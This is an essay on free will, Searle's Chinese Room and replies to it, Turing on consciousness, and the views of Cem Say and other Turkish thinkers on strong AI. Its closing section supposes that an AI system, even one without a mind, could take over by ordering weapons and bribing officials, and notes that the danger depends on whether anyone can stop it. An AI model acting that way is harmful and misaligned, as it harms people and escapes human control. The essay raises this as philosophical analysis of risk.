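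Incompatibilists hold that people are not free if their actions were settled before they were born. On this view, a deterministic program is unfree, and so is a deterministic brain. Adding chance does not give either of them control. To call people free and programs unfree, an incompatibilist therefore has to identify something in people beyond determined and random events, and explain why a machine could not have it too.

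Turkish philosophers have also taken up the question. Zambak (2018), in *Free Will and Artificial Intelligence*, calls free will one of the main challenges to AI. Doğan (2021) considers the real aim of AI research to be creating an artificial human mind. One could accept that such a mind made decisions for reasons and still argue that it was not free, because it was not a subject. Physical law alone cannot support that argument, since it governs brains as much as computers. The argument has to rest on what makes something a subject, and if that is experience, the dispute about free will becomes one about consciousness.

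## The Chinese Room, consciousness and Say's position on strong AI

In the 1970s Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, and his colleagues wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. The programs used "scripts", stored outlines of familiar events such as a restaurant meal. If a man in the story stormed out without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentioned this. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood what they read. John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980 in response to that claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

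### Searle's argument

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door, but to Searle they are only shapes. He uses the rule book to look up which shapes to send back, and the rules are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle would pass the Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it does not understand Chinese either.

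Searle later restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal: they manipulate symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents: a thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

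The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first premise is hard to deny. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person need not know that the symbols are chess moves. Say's 2005 article on Gödel's theorem treats programs in the same way. Anyone who thinks of programs this way should grant that a person could, in principle, work through one for Chinese.

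Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the room is supposed to make obvious. In *J. R. Searle ve Çin Odası Argümanı*, Onur (2016) says the argument attracts interest because it targets computationalism, one of the dominant theories of the mind.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding only in the man, who is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the boxes of symbols and the notes he makes as he works. The whole system might understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in the speaker's brain does.

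Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He could then leave the room and answer questions in the street. The whole system would now be inside him, but he still would not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in him does. Suppose he has memorised the rules and someone tells him the hamburger story in Chinese. He can then correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, but he has no idea if you ask him in English. Something in his head is keeping track of the story, and the English-speaking man has no access to it. Having him memorise the rules does not settle the original question of whether this amounts to understanding.

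The philosopher David Cole made a related point in 1984 by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. Since none of the neurons understood English, they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who did, and they would be wrong. The man in the room may be in the same position as one of these neurons. Cole's example shows that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that the room doesn't understand Chinese, though it does not show that the room does.

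The size of the task is another reason to distrust the intuition. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the Jones and Bergen experiment, does roughly 800 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation per second would need about 25,000 years to do the same. Searle could rightly reply that symbol manipulation is the same thing at any speed, but a reader who pictures a man leafing through a book is picturing something far simpler than any program that can hold a conversation.

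Proponents of the robot reply concede that the room does not understand, and try to add what they think is missing by putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. The symbol for "hamburger" would appear when a hamburger is in front of the robot and lead the robot to pick it up. The computer's symbols would then be connected to things in the world, as a child's words are.

Searle answered that accepting the reply already means giving up strong AI in his sense, because the reply requires more than the right program. He also thought the additions would not help. The man could sit inside the robot, receive the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols, and send out symbols that, unknown to him, moved the robot's arms.

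Searle is right on the first point, because if understanding requires cameras and arms, no program is sufficient for it. But this doesn't show that machines cannot understand, since engineers can build robots. The second point has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it shows that the man learns nothing about hamburgers, when the claim was about the robot.

### What Say's work implies about the room

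Say is most likely to have discussed the Chinese Room in "Akla doğru" (*Cogito*, 1998), *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* (2018) and his *Oksijen* columns. Podcast listings also name him as a guest on Açık Radyo's programme *Açık Bilinç* in 2017 and 2018, and he discussed AI on Habertürk in September 2022. Of these sources, this account uses only one passage from *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ*, so it leaves open whether he accepts either reply to Searle.

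His technical work does bear on the third premise. In their paper on TOY, the Turkish language platform, he and his colleagues held that meaning comes from the links between concepts. If links between symbols can give the symbols meaning, the third premise is false, at least for a program with enough of the right links.

This is closer to the systems reply than to the robot reply, because the links are inside the program and the account doesn't require a camera. It therefore faces an objection that the robot reply avoids. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone could go from one definition to the next forever without finding out that one of the words means "hamburger". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this objection in 1990. The TOY paper's comparison with a dictionary does not answer it, because a human reader already knows what some of the words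 refer to. The network might still pick up a good deal, since the pattern of links around "hamburger" differs from the pattern around "umbrella". The central disagreement between their view and Searle's is whether a pattern can ever be enough.

The TOY paper defines "understanding" without requiring experience, which in practice separates understanding from consciousness. But this is a working definition for people building a program, and it would be a mistake to read it as a theory of consciousness.

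### Turing on consciousness

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding. By 2010 he was describing its conclusion as being about consciousness too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift. Someone could hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

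Gottfried Leibniz, the 17th-century philosopher, proposed an older thought experiment about consciousness itself. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill so that a visitor could walk in. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. This is a real puzzle, but it applies to brains as well as computers. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see cells releasing chemicals but nothing that explained the pain of a toothache.

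In his 1950 paper, Turing answered an objection about consciousness that the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised the year before. Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, we instead follow what Turing called a polite convention that everyone thinks, and we rely on what people say and do.

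Turing then imagined questioning a machine about its own sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance. He thought most people who made the argument from consciousness would abandon it rather than doubt that other people have minds. He admitted that consciousness was somewhat mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question.

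Searle heard a version of this reply in 1980 and dismissed it briefly. He said he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. This is fair, but Turing's practical question remains, because we still have to decide what counts as evidence of a mind.

Our evidence that other people have experiences goes beyond their behaviour. They have brains like ours, grew up as we did and share our evolutionary history. When your neighbour hits her thumb and cries out, you can reasonably infer that she is in pain, because you feel pain when you do the same. A chatbot shares none of this background. It has also learned from a huge amount of text by people who do feel pain, so we should expect it to write convincingly about pain whether or not it feels any. Its fluency about pain is therefore weak evidence of experience.

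Turing's reply is stronger when applied to understanding. If a machine can explain why "a winter's day" would not suit the sonnet, and can answer further questions it was not prepared for, it is hard to say what else understanding the sonnet would require, unless one insists that understanding includes experience.

### Say's statements of 2017 and 2018

In August 2017, Say told Australia's SBS Turkish that machines can be more intelligent than humans, according to the summary by Ozuner (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence with Prof. Cem Say*. The summary includes no date by which he expected this and no mention of consciousness.

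He and two colleagues were interviewed for Boğaziçi University's *Future nightmare of humanity is not evil robots, it's unemployment* after reports, also in 2017, that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. Say explained that the programmers had forgotten to include a rule about speaking English, so the program drifted away from English grammar. He said they stopped it and trained it again, this time also rewarding proper English.

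His former co-author Levent Akın took a more restrictive view of human-level AI in the same interview. Akın said that nobody could build it with the techniques available then, and that a program could do only what its makers designed it for, so a chess program could not diagnose patients. Say made neither claim, and the second is outdated now that general-purpose language models exist.

Asked who would be responsible if a robot hurt someone, Say thought responsibility would work much as it does for lift accidents, which treats the robot as a product. He added that AI could work as a judge or a police officer, but asked whether it could determine its own guilt for a crime it had committed. He did not think we were ready for that, "at least not in the short term", though he did not claim that a machine could never be guilty. Courts usually ask what an accused person knew and intended, so a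 machine's guilt would raise the question of whether it has a mind.

These statements support the possibility of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. They don't establish Say's position on strong AI in Searle's sense, because a machine could outperform everyone and still, like the Chinese Room, understand nothing. Neither these statements nor the passage from his 2018 book shows that he changed his mind.

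### Two Turkish philosophers against machine minds

Erciyes (2024), in *Turing Testinin Davranışçı ve İşlevselci Yorumu*, concludes that a machine cannot, even in principle, have a conscious intelligence equal to a human's. Part of the argument is that describing intelligence only as behaviour leaves out too much. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that calling people clever describes what they do and tend to do, so on his theory a machine that solves hard problems is also clever. Erciyes objects that the theory gives us no way to ask whether the machine understands its solution.

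The other part comes from Searle. Erciyes argues that a system without meaning also lacks consciousness, because things have meaning only when conscious beings give it to them. People call an earthquake a disaster, but the word means nothing to the earthquake. That is true, but an earthquake does not use the word. A program that reads about a disaster and works out that people will need tents does use it, and we cannot tell from the earthquake example whether this is enough for meaning.

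Erciyes also discusses Searle's remark that a program simulating digestion will not digest a pizza, and asks whether thinking is like that. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. In the TOY paper's account, understanding is like addition. Consciousness might still be like digestion and depend on what the brain is made of and does physically. In that case Erciyes would be right that a program cannot be conscious, and Say could still be right that machines can be more intelligent than people.

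Celilzade's (2025) position in *Yapay Zekâ* directly contradicts Say's. Celilzade argues that AI cannot reach the level of human intelligence and finds the arguments for weak AI more coherent than those for strong AI. Someone who believes in machine minds can accept weak AI in Searle's sense, but Celilzade defines it as the view that machines cannot have minds like ours, so favoring it amounts to rejecting strong AI.

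Celilzade complains that Turing made the objections to machine thinking look too simple. Turing treated the claim that only souls think as theology, and replied that God's power would be limited if he could not give a machine a soul. Celilzade notes that Descartes had defended the same claim as philosophy. The complaint is reasonable, but Descartes's reasons are weaker now. He held that machines could never put words together to convey thoughts, and that they would do some things better than people but inevitably fail at others. The first claim was wrong as a prediction about behaviour, since chatbots can now pass the Turing test. The second still describes many machines, but people's abilities are often uneven too, so unevenness does not show that a mind is absent.

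Celilzade also relies on Gödel's theorem, which ended the hope that one formal system could settle every mathematical question. The theorem would count against machine minds only if people were free of the same limit, and Lucas and Penrose did not show that they are.

Not every Turkish philosopher agrees with Searle. *Yapay Bilinç Tartışmasında Biyolojik Doğalcı Yaklaşımın Hataları* ("Errors of the Biological Naturalist Approach in the Artificial Consciousness Debate") criticises his view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that no program can produce. Searle also held that science can study consciousness objectively, from the outside. If so, it seems that research should determine which physical systems are conscious, and that ruling out computers beforehand is premature.

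### Question 44 and the fear of an uprising

In question 44 of his 2018 book, Say ranked oppression by people using AI above an AI uprising, referring to particular methods he had just described. In a 2019 speech, Ulusaler listed automated censorship, real-time surveillance and profiling as tools that were strengthening authoritarian governments, then quoted Say's passage.

The risk of oppression does not depend on machine minds. The risk of an uprising might, but Say judged it by timing and relative size. In the Boğaziçi University interview, he called the risk of existential threats "negligibly small in the near future" compared with economic effects such as unemployment. He did not say that this was because machines will never want anything, which would have made his judgement depend on a view about their minds. He also cannot have dismissed an uprising on the ground that machines would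 always be too weak, since he thought they can be more intelligent than people.

An uprising would not require a mind in Searle's sense either. Suppose the rule book in the Chinese Room produced orders to buy weapons and bribe officials. The man would not know what he was sending out, and perhaps nothing in the room would, but the weapons would still arrive. The danger depends on how capable the system is, what its program steers it towards and whether anyone can stop it. A person could accept Searle's full argument and still fear an uprising more than Say did, because they expected capable machines sooner or had less trust in our ability to control them.
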